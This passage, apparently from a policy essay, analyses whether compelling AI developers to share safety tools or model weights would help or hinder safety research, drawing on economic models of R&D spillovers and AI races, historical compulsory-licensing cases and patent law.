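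Suppose a developer could spend 10 on a test that shows whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. The test would prevent an expected 30 in harm to the public, but it would save the developer nothing and attract no customers. The developer would not build the test even if it could keep it secret, so a duty to share would not change that decision. A government grant of slightly more than 10 would get the test built, and the government could make sharing it a condition of the grant.

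Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that much work on catastrophic risk gives a company no clear competitive edge, because such risks are rare and uncertain. Stopping a model from making things up would give the company a large edge. Trout notes that everyday safety is hard to separate from product quality, so competition already rewards it. A duty to share would therefore discourage everyday safety work more than work on catastrophic risk, which the market neglects.

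Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have more or much more priority. When the question's examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions, the combined share stayed the same but fewer respondents chose "much more". Trout takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are especially neglected. But the survey measured opinion rather than spending, and companies probably have more to gain from some of this work now than they did then. The European Commission's questions about escaped agents, for example, give OpenAI and Anthropic a reason to want better containment.

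Developers already publish a good deal of safety research voluntarily, as Bucknall and Trager's count of papers showed. This suggests that, for many results, a company gains more from the reputation or recruits that publishing brings than from secrecy. A duty to share those results would put little burden on developers and give outsiders little that they don't already have.

Besides public grants, Trout suggests making developers insure against catastrophic risks, ideally through one insurer that they own together. The insurer would pay for safety research and benefit from fewer claims at every company, so it would lose nothing by sharing what it found. American car insurers already fund a joint institute that rates vehicles for crash safety. However, an insurer would have little reason to fund a new way of building AI that none of its customers uses. Trout works for an AI insurance company,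 but the company did not fund Trout's research.

### How spillovers affect research

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, provide a standard model of research that benefits competitors. Two companies do research to reduce their production costs, then compete to sell the same product. Each unit of research lowers a company's own unit cost by 1 and its rival's by $\beta$. This spillover runs from 0, when the rival gains nothing, to 1, when it gains as much as the company that did the work. Free compelled sharing would push $\beta$ towards 1.

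If the companies choose their research separately, each does

$$x^* = \frac{(a-A)(2-\beta)}{4.5b\gamma-(2-\beta)(1+\beta)}$$

Here $a$ is the highest price any customer would pay, $A$ is the unit cost before research, $b$ is how quickly the price falls as output grows, and $\gamma$ is how quickly research becomes more expensive. If the companies plan their research together but still compete for customers, each does

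$$\hat{x} = \frac{(a-A)(1+\beta)}{4.5b\gamma-(1+\beta)^2}$$

The table applies these formulas with $a-A=1$ and $b\gamma=2$, values chosen only for illustration. Each company's total cost reduction is $(1+\beta)$ times its own research, because it also benefits from its rival's research.

| Spillover | Research, chosen separately | Cost reduction | Research, chosen jointly | Cost reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
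| **0** | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| **0.5** | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| **1** | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

When the companies choose separately how much research to do, going from no sharing to full sharing halves each one's research, as opponents of compulsion would expect. But each company then benefits fully from both research programmes, so research reduces its costs by as much as it did without sharing. Each company also spends only a quarter as much on research, because research costs in the model rise with the square of the amount done. Partial sharing reduces costs the most. These results follow from the first formula whatever the values of the other terms.

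Joint planning changes the result because each company considers how its research helps the other. Once the spillover exceeds 0.5, companies that plan together do more research than those that choose separately. With full sharing, they do almost three times as much in this example. A duty to share might therefore work better if developers could also plan safety research together. The antitrust reforms that Felstead proposes would make this easier.

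In the model, companies can reduce their research a little at a time. But a company cannot build half of a misuse classifier with a fixed cost of 10, so a lower return may lead it to build none, as in the first example. Research in the model also benefits a company only by lowering its production costs, so the model is a poor guide to tools that mainly protect the public.

In a later correction to the article, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) add that general research usually spills over more than applied development. A duty to share would change little for a published evaluation method, which already spreads easily, or for a probe that works on only one model. It would matter most for tools that work on many models but that developers now keep secret, such as a good misuse classifier.

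### Sharing weights and the race between developers

Sharing weights can also change which developer is ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI succeeds without a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus $s$ wins.

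A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is the "enmity" between them. At $e=1$ a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at $e=0$ a team does not mind which team succeeds.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. To overtake a leader with safety $s$, the second team must cut its own safety to just below $s-\Delta$, which would then be its chance of success. If it holds back instead, it can expect $s(1-e)$. It will therefore hold back as long as

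$$s(1-e) \geq s-\Delta, \quad \text{or} \quad s \leq \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

The leader can maintain a safety level of $\Delta/e$, its lead divided by the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.8, the safety level is 0.5. If compelled sharing of weights cut the lead to 0.1, the safety level would fall to 0.125 and the risk of disaster would rise from 50% to 87.5%.

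Armstrong and colleagues suggest that sharing could also lower enmity by building trust. In this example, enmity would have to fall from 0.8 to 0.2 to keep safety at 0.5. That seems unlikely if a law requires only a single release of today's weights, because the winner would still keep the next model to itself. A permanent duty that also covered future models would reduce enmity more, because losing teams could still use the winner's AI.

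Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, analyses a very strong version of permanent sharing. Several developers choose how much computing power to spend on making their models more capable. Moving faster improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize but adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin them all. A developer will accept another month's delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard (the monthly risk added up over the period) by at least

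$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

where $N$ is the number of developers, $r$ is the monthly discount rate, $\kappa$ is how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and $\pi$ is the prize's share of the industry's value. With Gan's figures for three developers, the delay must reduce the hazard by 8.25 percentage points. If they set one pace together, a reduction of 0.25 points is enough.

If every developer immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable, no one could get ahead. Each would also bear the full risk its work added, because its discoveries would speed up everyone. The required reduction would therefore fall to 0.25 points, as it does with a common pace. In Gan's main scenario, this slower pace stretches the last stage of AI development from 18 to 69 months and lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. These figures are illustrative. The 75% comes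 from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the slower pace lowers it to about 4%.

The laws under discussion would fall well short of this ideal. Gan notes that a delay before publication restores part of the lead, that developers may keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can use what is published. Upadhyay and colleagues' analog models, for example, would come out late and reveal only part of how the frontier model works. Sharing could also add competitors. In the main scenario, going from three developers to four raises the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 95%, and the risk from 75% to 81%. A company that received weights could become the fourth developer only if it had enough computing power of its own.

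Gan's model fixes the share of computing power spent on safety, so it cannot show whether sharing would make developers invest less in safety. It does suggest that developers would respond to better safety research by moving faster, which would offset some of the benefit. If safety research became 25% more productive and developers kept the same pace, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. In the model they speed up, so it falls only to 66%. A safety tool that everyone shared might lose some of its benefit in the same way.

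Compelled access would also reveal how capable each company's AI models are, and theoretical studies differ on whether that makes the race safer. Armstrong and colleagues find that the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. But Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that adjust their speed over time and find that being able to hide new capabilities until release makes it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) similarly describes companies that would stop if their rivals did, but keep going when they cannot observe one another well.

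The difference probably comes from timing. In the 2013 model, teams choose their level of safety only once, so a close rival cannot respond later. Companies that can observe each other continuously can slow down together and speed up again if one of them cheats. Frontier developers are closer to the second case because they release models repeatedly. They could coordinate in this way without exchanging weights if a regulator or outside evaluator tested their unreleased models and reported the models' capabilities.

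### How developers might avoid a duty

A developer could escape a duty to share separate safety tools by building their functions into its main model. Suppose training the model to recognise misuse costs 12, while building a separate classifier costs 10. With the trained model, the developer would still avoid 8 in losses and keep its advantage of 6, for a net gain of 2. If it built the classifier and had to share it for free, it would lose 2. The developer would therefore have a reason to choose the more expensive design, which its rivals could not use. Outsiders would also find the safeguard harder to test separately, and the developer might have to retrain the model to update it.

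A licence fee reduces this temptation. If each rival paid a fee of 2, the developer would also gain 2 from the separate classifier, and at a fee of 3 it would gain 4. The law could instead cover any part of a model that performs a safety function, but the developer might then have to reveal the model's weights or training methods. That would give the developer more to lose by sharing and more reason to avoid the duty.

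Developers might also write less down. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated documents in 2025 on how they plan to manage risks from more capable models. Most such efforts are still voluntary. If competitors could learn what to ask for from a detailed description of a safety method, a company might make its next document vaguer or leave the method out. It might also hand over a tool's code without the settings and experience needed to make it work.

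A company could take this only so far, because its own engineers need records to maintain a tool, and the EU and California already require some documentation. But a company can meet those rules without giving a rival enough detail to copy its tools. Nobody knows how many developers would go to this trouble.

Evaluation suites would be relatively hard to hide, because a developer that cites a test result to show its model is safe has to say which test it used. They also tend to reveal less about how a model works than its training methods do. But a rival could train its model on the shared questions and score well without making the model safer. An independent evaluator could hold back some of the questions while developers shared the method and scoring rules.

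## What earlier forced sharing did to research

Governments have forced owners in other industries to share patents, research tools and telephone networks. Some economists have measured how much research people did after gaining access, and others have studied whether the owners kept investing. The two outcomes can move in opposite directions, so a law compelling access to AI safety tools could increase outside research and still lead developers to build fewer tools.

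### What American chemists did with German patents

During the First World War the United States confiscated more than 4,500 American chemical patents from enemy owners, most of them German. The Chemical Foundation then licensed 727 of them to 326 American firms, mainly between 1919 and 1922, for less than the market price. Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, asked whether the licences helped American inventors. The licences might instead have discouraged invention, because a firm that can cheaply make a German dye has less reason to invent its own.

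The US patent office sorts inventions into narrow categories. American firms had taken at least one licence in 336 of the 7,248 chemical categories that Moser and Voena studied. They compared the change in American patenting in those 336 categories with the change in the others, a method known as difference-in-differences. Tariffs and better scientific training helped American chemists in both groups, so the comparison should largely cancel them out. The basic equation is

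$$P_{ct} = \beta L_c T_t + \gamma F_{ct} + \delta_t + f_c + \varepsilon_{ct}$$

Here $P_{ct}$ is the number of patents that American inventors obtained in category $c$ in year $t$. $L_c$ is 1 for a category with a licence and 0 otherwise, and $T_t$ is 1 for years after 1918. $F_{ct}$ is the number of foreign inventors' patents, $\delta_t$ and $f_c$ allow for differences between years and between categories, and $\varepsilon_{ct}$ is the unexplained remainder. $\beta$ is the effect of licensing.

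The increase came to 0.151 extra patents a year in each licensed category. The average category produced 0.619 a year after the war, so this is a rise of about 24%, or some 50 extra patents a year across all 336 categories. Moser and Voena's other estimates mostly range from 16% to 40%. As a check, they looked at French inventors, who could not use the licences, and found no similar rise in the same categories.

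A harder problem is that American firms chose which patents to license. If they chose fields where demand was already growing, patenting would have risen there anyway. But they seem to have chosen fields where they were weak. Before the war, American inventors produced 50% of the patents in the categories where firms later took licences, compared with 85% across all categories with confiscated patents on offer. When Moser and Voena based their estimate on the patents on offer, which the firms did not choose, the effect of each licence was larger.

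The benefit first became statistically clear in patents granted in 1927 and reached full strength only from 1931. A patent took two or three years to grant, so inventors applied for most of the additional patents six to nine years after the licences.

One reason for the delay is that a licence protected a firm from lawsuits but did not give it the knowledge to use the invention. The Winthrop Chemical Company acquired the German firm Bayer's patents and production machinery but could not make the 63 drugs it was supposed to sell, because the German supervisors were in jail or out of the country and nobody else knew how to run the machines. Du Pont's first batches of indigo, a blue dye, came out green. BASF's patents on the Haber-Bosch process for making ammonia gave exact temperatures and pressures but left out details of the catalyst, and American firms took nearly a decade to reproduce the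 process.

Model weights differ from these patents because a laboratory with enough computing power could run a copied model immediately. A safety-training method is more like the Haber-Bosch process, because a developer could hand over an accurate description that left out what another company would need to use it.

Newer patents also helped more than older ones. A licence on a patent with 17 years left added between 0.10 and 0.17 American patents a year, while a licence on one with a single year left added 0.01 at most. Moser and Voena suggest that this is because older inventions become obsolete sooner. Frontier models become obsolete much faster than dyes did, so a duty to give access only to retired models would probably help researchers much less than a duty to give access to current ones.

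### What the German owners did next

German companies kept patenting at home, so the same licences can be used to test how owners respond. Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2015), in *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?*, collected 79,591 German chemical patents applied for between 1900 and 1930 and sorted them into 212 fields. American firms had licensed at least one German-owned patent in 101 of those fields.

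In those 101 licensed fields, German inventors applied for an average of 10.77 patents a year up to 1918 and 16.49 afterwards. In the other fields, the average rose from 5.05 to 5.54, so the increase was 5.23 patents a year larger in the licensed fields. Part of that difference arose because some fields were becoming more attractive to inventors everywhere, regardless of licensing. After allowing for foreign inventors' patents in the same fields, Baten and colleagues estimate the increase from licensing at 2.97 patents a year, or 28% of the earlier average.

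Companies might have filed more patents without doing more research, for instance to obstruct a competitor. German renewal fees offer a way to check. Keeping a patent alive for five years cost 550 marks (between $2,670 and $14,700 in 2012 money), so an owner would not usually pay for a worthless one. The number of patents that lasted at least five years rose by 17%, which suggests that some of the additional filing was tactical but much of it reflected real inventions.

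Those figures cover all German inventors. For the 50 companies whose own patents the Americans had licensed, the increase in the licensed fields was 91%. But the largest of these companies formed the IG Farben cartel at the end of 1924 and divided products among themselves, which changed who patented what. Excluding the years after 1924 lowers the increase to 35%, but could also leave out inventions that took longer to develop. Either way, the owners patented more after losing control of their American patents. Azo dyes, the field with the most licensed patents, were an exception. German patenting there fell from about 29 patents a year to 24, and Baten and colleagues point out that makers of war-related chemicals such as dyes had too much capacity once the war ended.

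They attribute the general rise to competition. American firms had begun to invent in the licensed fields, and more German firms had too. Among German companies that had lost no patents to licensing, the average number active in each licensed field rose from 2.29 to 3.90. Patenting increased most where a few firms had dominated. Supporters of compelled access could reasonably cite this, since a few developers dominate frontier AI.

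Two features of the episode, however, limit what it can show about AI. The American licences left the owners with their German patents and any know-how the patents didn't disclose, whereas a developer that shares a misuse classifier with its competitors loses its advantage everywhere at once. The seizure also looked like a one-off result of the war. Baten and colleagues warn that firms may invest less if they expect repeated licensing, and conclude that the policy promotes innovation only if governments can credibly promise to reserve it for emergencies. A statute requiring developers to share each new safety tool would give them good reason to expect repetition.

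### Bell's patents

In 1956 the Bell System, which dominated American telephone service and made its own equipment, settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license all its existing patents without royalties. The government had accused Bell of shutting other manufacturers out of the market for telephone equipment. Bell's patents also covered inventions unrelated to telephones.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) found in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* that the decree increased innovation building on Bell's patents by 17%. Young and small companies accounted for most of the increase. Patents can matter more to such companies than to large ones. In a column on the study, Watzinger and colleagues describe a growing concern that dominant firms use patents to keep start-ups away from key technologies.

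The published version (2020) compares Bell's patents with closely matched patents from other owners. It finds a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. Within telecommunications, Bell still ran the network and made the equipment it used. A small company could now copy a Bell switch without paying, but it had few customers if Bell bought from itself.

Something similar could happen with a tool such as a probe, which is of little use without the model it monitors. If the law made a developer share the probe but let it withhold access to the model, researchers could do little except adapt the method to an open model. An evaluation suite would be more useful because a laboratory can run it on any model it can query, much as manufacturers outside telecommunications could use Bell's patents without needing Bell.

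The 17% figure measures other people's research, so it cannot show whether Bell itself did less. The decree probably did not discourage Bell much, because it made existing patents free, and Bell had already done the research behind them. Bell also kept its telephone monopoly, which gave it a steady income to spend on research whether or not its patents earned anything. A frontier developer under pressure from several rivals does not have that kind of secure income.

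### Drug licences, imposed and threatened

Drug companies rely on patents more than most businesses do, so they should be among the first to cut research if compulsory licensing discourages it. *Compulsory Licensing*, by the economist David Friedman, describes an attempt to test this with six cases in which American drug companies had to license patents, usually as a condition of a merger. Later patent applications visibly fell in only one of the six cases.

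Friedman considers the sample tiny and the data too noisy to support a firm conclusion either way. The mergers also make the cases harder to interpret. A merged company may close laboratories for reasons unrelated to the licence, or file more patents because it is larger. The company could also have abandoned the merger, so it presumably valued the deal more than the exclusive rights it gave up, whereas a developer under a statutory duty would have no such choice.

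Governments can also change an owner's prospects without granting a licence. From 1997, countries including South Africa and Brazil tried to obtain cheap HIV drugs through compulsory licensing, and drug companies fought them. Baik, Lemus and Marshall (2025) report in *The Impact of Weakened Patent Rights on Innovation* that bad publicity forced an end to the disputes and led to lower prices. If a company drops a research project because it fears a licence, a study of granted licences alone will miss the loss. AI developers could also drop research because of a bill that never becomes law.

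### Engineered mice for academics

A safety researcher who wants to study a model is more like a biologist who needs a particular laboratory mouse than a manufacturer that needs a patent licence. The chemical company DuPont controlled the rights to certain genetically engineered mice. In the late 1990s the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, reached agreements that made these mice cheaper for academics to use.

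*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) tracked research that used mice introduced in earlier papers. It compared mice covered by the agreements with mice that were not, before and after the agreements took effect. Follow-on research on the covered mice increased significantly, mostly because scientists took the work in more varied directions rather than because more people pursued the same questions.

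According to the published abstract, new researchers entered the field, and scientists did not create fewer new engineered mice once the existing ones became easier to obtain. An earlier draft from 2008 gives a possible reason, which is that openness can increase the incentive to do both the original research and later work that builds on it.

This is better evidence about academic toolmakers than about companies. A scientist who creates a mouse may gain citations and collaborators when others use it, while a company would mainly lose sales. But the agreements eased access only for academics, so DuPont could still charge businesses. An AI developer would be in a similar position if it had to give access only to vetted researchers, because those researchers would not compete for its customers.

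NIH also negotiated the agreements with DuPont, and no statute set their terms. NIH could bargain on behalf of thousands of scientists whose work it paid for. AI safety researchers have no single funder with comparable bargaining power.

### Genome data under contract and under patent

Around 2000, a private company, Celera, and the publicly funded Human Genome Project were both sequencing the human genome. The public project released its data for anyone to use, while Celera sold access to its sequences under contracts that restricted their use. Celera's restrictions on a gene lasted until the public project sequenced that gene again, which took up to two years.

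Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, estimated that these restrictions reduced both the scientific research and the commercial products that later drew on each gene by about 20% to 30%, compared with 
what would have happened if the gene had been public from the beginning. The shortfall persisted after the data became public. Scientists may have built their projects around the genes they could use freely and seen little reason to switch later.

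The estimate compares Celera's restrictions with a world in which the same genes had always been public. It measures the effect on follow-on research and leaves open what Celera's investors would have done without the prospect of selling the data. If Celera sequenced some genes sooner than the public project would have, the 20% to 30% estimate does not count that benefit. No law forced Celera to share its data, but a publicly funded competitor made its exclusivity worthless.

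Patents on genes had no comparable effect. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, matched the gene sequences named in patent applications with later research and investment. Applicants had sought patents on genes that were already more valuable than others, so comparing patented genes with all the rest could hide any harm that patents did. Sampat and Williams therefore compared genes from successful and unsuccessful applications, since somebody had thought all of these worth patenting. On average, the patents made no important difference to follow-on work.

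The two results together suggest that how an owner excludes others matters a great deal. Patents are public, so scientists could read a patented gene's sequence and work with it, at the risk of a lawsuit that a university might never face. Celera's contracts controlled the data itself, so scientists who refused its terms did not get the sequence, and those who accepted could not freely share it with collaborators. However, the two studies covered different genes and different rights holders, so secrecy and contracts may not explain the whole gap between their results.

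AI developers protect weights, training data and unpublished safety tools roughly as Celera protected its data. If the inference is right, studies of patent licences underestimate how much outsiders would gain from access to AI systems, because they measure the effect of permission to use something outsiders could already read. They probably also underestimate the owner's loss. Licensing Bell's inventions revealed no secrets because its patents had already described them, whereas a developer that disclosed a secret training method could never make it secret again.

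### European telephone networks

European regulators made established telephone companies open their lines to competitors, which could then sell services without building their own networks. Like structured access, and unlike a patent licence, this duty requires the owner to keep serving outsiders on equipment it pays for.

In *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries* (2012), Grajek and Röller used data on more than 70 fixed-line operators in 20 countries over ten years. They found that access regulation reduced investment by individual companies and by the industry as a whole, so newcomers did not make up for what the established companies cut. Of the studies discussed here, this one most directly shows the outcome that opponents of compelled access expect.

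A simple comparison of strict and lenient countries could have been misleading, because regulators may adjust the rules in response to companies' investment. Grajek and Röller's model accounts for this, and for how established companies and newcomers react to each other's investments. They found signs of what economists call a commitment problem. Before a company builds a network, a regulator would like to promise that the company can profit from it. Once the network exists, the regulator has a reason to open it to competitors, and the company can anticipate this. Baten and colleagues raised the same concern about repeated patent licensing.

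Deutsche Telekom initiated and supported the research, as Grajek and Röller disclosed when presenting it. The company had to give competitors access to its network in Germany, so it had an obvious interest in the answer, though this doesn't prove that the research is wrong.

Evidence on how quickly people adopted broadband is less consistent. In OECD countries between 2003 and 2008, competition from companies using another company's network slowed adoption, while competition between separate networks sped it up. But an analysis of 2000 to 2008 found that access obligations made adoption faster. Both findings could be compatible with Grajek and Röller's. Cheap access to existing lines might bring more households online in the short run while giving companies less reason to build the next network.

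None of this measures research, and laying cable differs from inventing a safety tool. The competitors on a telephone network also took the owner's customers, which a university group studying a model's activations would not do. The comparison fits better if the law requires a developer to serve rivals, or to serve so many researchers that it has to buy extra chips. A developer that had to provide computing power below cost would have a reason to provide less.

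### Carmakers and pollution-control patents

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over the carmakers' 1955 agreement to license patents on pollution-control devices to one another without royalties. The agreement could spread a good device quickly, but a company that invented one would gain no lead over the others.

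The government alleged that the patent agreement was part of a conspiracy, dating back to 1953, to avoid competing over pollution control. It accused the companies of agreeing to install new devices only on a common date, trying several times to delay installation, and restricting publicity about their research. The carmakers settled in October 1969 without a trial. They admitted no wrongdoing, and the court did not rule on whether they had conspired. The settlement barred the alleged practices and required the companies to offer the shared patents to outsiders, also without royalties.

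Nobody proved that research had slowed, so the case doesn't show how free sharing affects safety work. The carmakers also had another reason to hold back, since cleaner exhaust mainly benefits the public and drivers may not pay more for it. Still, the allegations describe a plausible danger for AI, because developers that share their safeguards freely could also come to an understanding that none will spend much on better ones.

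A legal duty differs from such an agreement in who controls the timing. Companies that meet to exchange patents can also agree that none will install a device before the others, and each can check whether the rest comply. A statute can require sharing while leaving each company free to adopt a safeguard first, or it can set a deadline for all of them. Antitrust relief for joint safety work, such as Felstead proposes, could let developers agree to delay a dangerous model, but it would need to keep them from agreeing to delay a safeguard.

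However, banning collusion would not restore the incentive to build, because free sharing removes the maker's advantage whether companies choose it or the law requires it.

### How closely each case resembles AI

The ratings below depend on what the owner shared, who received it and whether the owner could expect to share again. They exclude security because none of these studies measured what happens when an attacker obtains the asset.

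| Case | Weights | Safety tools | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| **German chemical patents** | Low | Medium | Licensees received permission without know-how, a likely problem with safety-training methods too. The owners could treat the seizure as a one-off |
| **Bell's patents** | Low | Medium | The patents were already public. Like an evaluation suite, many of them were useful to people who did not depend on the owner |
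| **Drug licences** | Low | Low | The licences covered patented drugs, usually as part of a merger deal |
| **Engineered mice** | Medium | High | Academics gained a research tool while the owner could still charge businesses. Nobody can copy a mouse over the internet |
| **Celera's genome data** | Medium | High | Contracts protected valuable information that was easy to copy, but a public competitor ended the restrictions and no law did |
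| **Gene patents** | Low | Low | Anyone could read the sequence, whereas developers keep weights and many tools secret |
| **European telephone networks** | Low for a copied file, medium for hosted access | Low | The owner had to keep serving others on its own equipment, but they were competing for its customers |
| **Carmakers' pollution patents** | Low | Medium | A few rivals shared technology that protected the public, but they did so by agreement and nobody measured the effect on research |

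## Where the patent analogy holds and where it fails

Compulsory patent licences are the most familiar way for a government to give others access to a private technology, and detailed rules govern when the government can grant one and what the patent owner receives. Those rules would suit some safety tools fairly well, but they suit model weights badly because a patent owner has already published the invention, while the developer of a closed model keeps its weights secret.

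### How a compulsory licence works

Article 31 of the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights* (2017), known as TRIPS, sets conditions that member countries must follow when they let someone use a patented invention without the owner's consent. It mostly leaves the grounds for doing so to each country. In *Compulsory Licensing of Patented Inventions*, Thomas (2013) lists the usual ones, including emergencies, public health, breaches of antitrust law and an owner's failure to use the invention in the country. However, a government can license patented semiconductor technology only for public non-commercial use or to remedy anticompetitive conduct, so a shortage of AI chips would not justify a licence for a commercial rival.

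The applicant must normally first try to get a licence from the owner on reasonable commercial terms, though a government can waive this step in an emergency or for public non-commercial use. The authority judges each request on its merits and limits the licence to a stated purpose. The owner can keep using the invention and licensing it to others. The licensee must mainly supply the domestic market, and the authority must be able to end the licence once the reasons for it have gone and are unlikely to return. The owner receives "adequate remuneration", which takes account of the licence's economic value. The owner can also have an independent body review both the licence and the payment.

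Article 31 also covers follow-on inventions. If someone patents an improvement that they cannot use without infringing an earlier patent, a government can license the earlier patent to them, and the earlier patent's owner can claim a licence to the improvement in return. This could help a researcher who improved on a patented misuse classifier. But the improvement must have "considerable economic significance", which may be hard to show for a tool that mainly protects the public.

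India applied rules of this kind to Nexavar, a cancer drug made by Bayer. Natco, an Indian generic drug maker, sought a licence in 2011. In March 2012 the patent controller found that Bayer had supplied too little of the drug, charged more than the public could reasonably afford and not made it in India. The controller let Natco make a generic version on the condition that it paid Bayer 6% of its net sales. An appeal board raised the rate to 7% a year later.

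### Government use and pollution-control patents in the United States

The US patent code has no general provision for compulsory licences. But under section 1498 of Title 28 of the US Code, the federal government can use any patented invention, or have a contractor use it, without asking the owner. The owner cannot get a court order to stop this and can only sue the government for "reasonable and entire compensation". Thomas notes that courts generally limit compensation to a reasonable royalty, meaning what a willing manufacturer would pay and still make a reasonable profit. New York University's Engelberg Center points out that even the prospect of government use can help officials negotiate.

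A federal agency that tested AI models could therefore use a patented evaluation method immediately and settle the price later. A university group pursuing its own research question would not have this protection, because it would not be working for the government. It can be unclear whether work counts as being for the government. In a patent suit over Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, the government argued that section 1498 shielded the company because it had made the doses under government contracts. The parties disputed whether vaccines intended for private individuals were for the government's benefit.

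American courts can also grant something close to a compulsory licence. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2006, a judge who finds that a company has infringed a patent can let it keep using the invention and pay a royalty. Judges still usually order infringers to stop. Thomas finds that they are less likely to do so when the invention is a small component of a larger product, as a misuse classifier inside an AI service could be.

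The Clean Air Act has a patent-licensing provision that is closer to the AI debate. Congress added it in 1970, a year after the carmakers settled the case over their pollution-control patents, so that companies could get the technology they needed to meet new standards. According to OpenJurist's *42 USC 7608*, it applies only if a company needs a patented invention to comply with certain emission rules, cannot reasonably obtain it and has no reasonable alternative. The lack of a licence must also threaten a substantial loss of competition.

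Under eCFR's *Mandatory Patent Licenses* (1994), a company must first make reasonable efforts to get a licence from the patent's owner. It can then petition the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which can apply to the Attorney General for a licence covering a single patent. If the Attorney General certifies that the conditions are met, a federal court can order the owner to grant the licence on reasonable terms. The licence covers only the uses the company needs for compliance, and only in the United States.

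Nobody appears to have used this provision. Thomas found no instance by 2013, and *Public Patent Powers*, a later survey of American statutes in the *Michigan Law Review*, reports that the EPA and the Justice Department have never requested such a licence. Some commentators think the threat alone persuades owners to offer reasonable terms. The survey also cites the possibility that the EPA never considered using its power. Either way, the provision's record cannot show whether licensing pollution-control patents helps or harms research.

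Congress could copy the provision for AI safety tools, but the provision depends on a binding technical standard. California and New York require developers to publish their safety plans but don't require any particular safeguard. A company could therefore rarely prove that it needed a rival's patented classifier to obey the law.

Agencies have also been reluctant to license inventions that the government helped pay for. The Bayh-Dole Act lets them do so if, for example, the owner has not met a public health or safety need. According to *Public Patent Powers*, no agency has used this power, and the National Institutes of Health has rejected every petition. When petitioners complained about high drug prices, the NIH replied that the drugs were already on the market. If the government funded a misuse classifier, requiring the recipient to share it as a condition of the original grant would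 probably be more dependable than relying on a right to demand a licence later.

### What a patent owner has already published

Model weights, like patented inventions, are non-rival. Two factories can use the same chemical process at once, unless the patent's owner stops one of them.

The important difference between patents and frontier models is disclosure. TRIPS requires a patent applicant to describe the invention clearly and completely enough for a skilled person to carry it out. A compulsory licence therefore only gives a competitor legal permission to use information that anyone can already read.

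American law makes an exception for inventions whose publication might endanger national security. Defence agencies can order the Patent Office to keep an application secret, and more than 6,000 such orders were in force at the end of the 2022 financial year. Even then, a company cannot hold a patent on a secret invention, because the office cannot grant the patent until it publishes the application.

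Developers of closed models keep their weights secret. In *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, Tishler (2026), a lawyer, writes that frontier weights "comfortably satisfy" the American test for a trade secret. A competitor who independently builds an equally good model therefore needs no licence, whereas someone who independently develops a patented method usually does. People who cannot build such a model themselves need the weights file as well as permission to use it.

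### A patented method and a file of weights

Suppose a small AI developer asks a large one to license its patented method of detecting misuse and to share its frontier model weights, which the small developer says it wants for safety research. The large developer refuses both requests, and the small one asks the government to intervene.

The small developer can read the published patent for the method and judge whether the method would help. The authority can then permit the developer to build its own version. The developer may have to collect its own examples of dangerous prompts, since the patent need not include the large developer's data. That would take time, but a competent team could probably do it. Natco similarly received permission to make its own product.

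Permission to use the weights would be useless unless the authority could also order the large developer to deliver them. Article 31 provides no such power, because it concerns the use of an invention described in a patent. With the weights, the small developer could run the model without having to reproduce anything, so compelled delivery would be more useful to the recipient than a patent licence and more dangerous for the owner.

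The authority could limit either permission to a stated purpose, but the limit on the weights would be much harder to enforce. Natco had to sell its drug openly, so Bayer could see the product and a court could examine the sales. The small developer could use the weights on private servers to answer customers' questions or train a competing model. Tishler describes a similar difficulty in lawsuits over distillation. A company may say it collected another model's answers only to check its own system, and the model's owner then has to prove the company used them for training. A company with the weights could generate those answers itself, leaving no record on the owner's servers.

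Granting the request for weights would also transfer far more than the research needs. The method licence covers one way of detecting misuse, while the weights contain whatever the model learned about refusing dangerous requests, along with everything it learned about programming, law and medicine, which customers pay for. Nobody knows how to separate out the part that matters for safety, so a researcher who wants to study refusals would receive the whole commercial product.

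The recipient would also need enough computing power to run the model. Patent law has dealt with a similar problem in countries without drug factories, which gain little from permission to make a medicine. WTO members added Article 31*bis* to TRIPS so that a manufacturer in another country could make the drug under licence and export it. A cloud company could likewise run the model for the small developer, but one more organisation would then hold the weights.

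Legal delay would do less damage to the request for the method than to a request for a model. More than a year passed between Natco's application and the appeal board's decision, but cancer patients still needed the same drug. Open models follow the best closed ones closely enough that, after a case of that length, an applicant seeking a model might be able to download one as good. Some grounds for a licence would take even longer. Under the Paris Convention, an older patent treaty, an applicant who seeks a licence because the owner has not used the invention must wait until at least three years after the patent was granted. A good method of detecting misuse might still be useful after that, perhaps on newer models.

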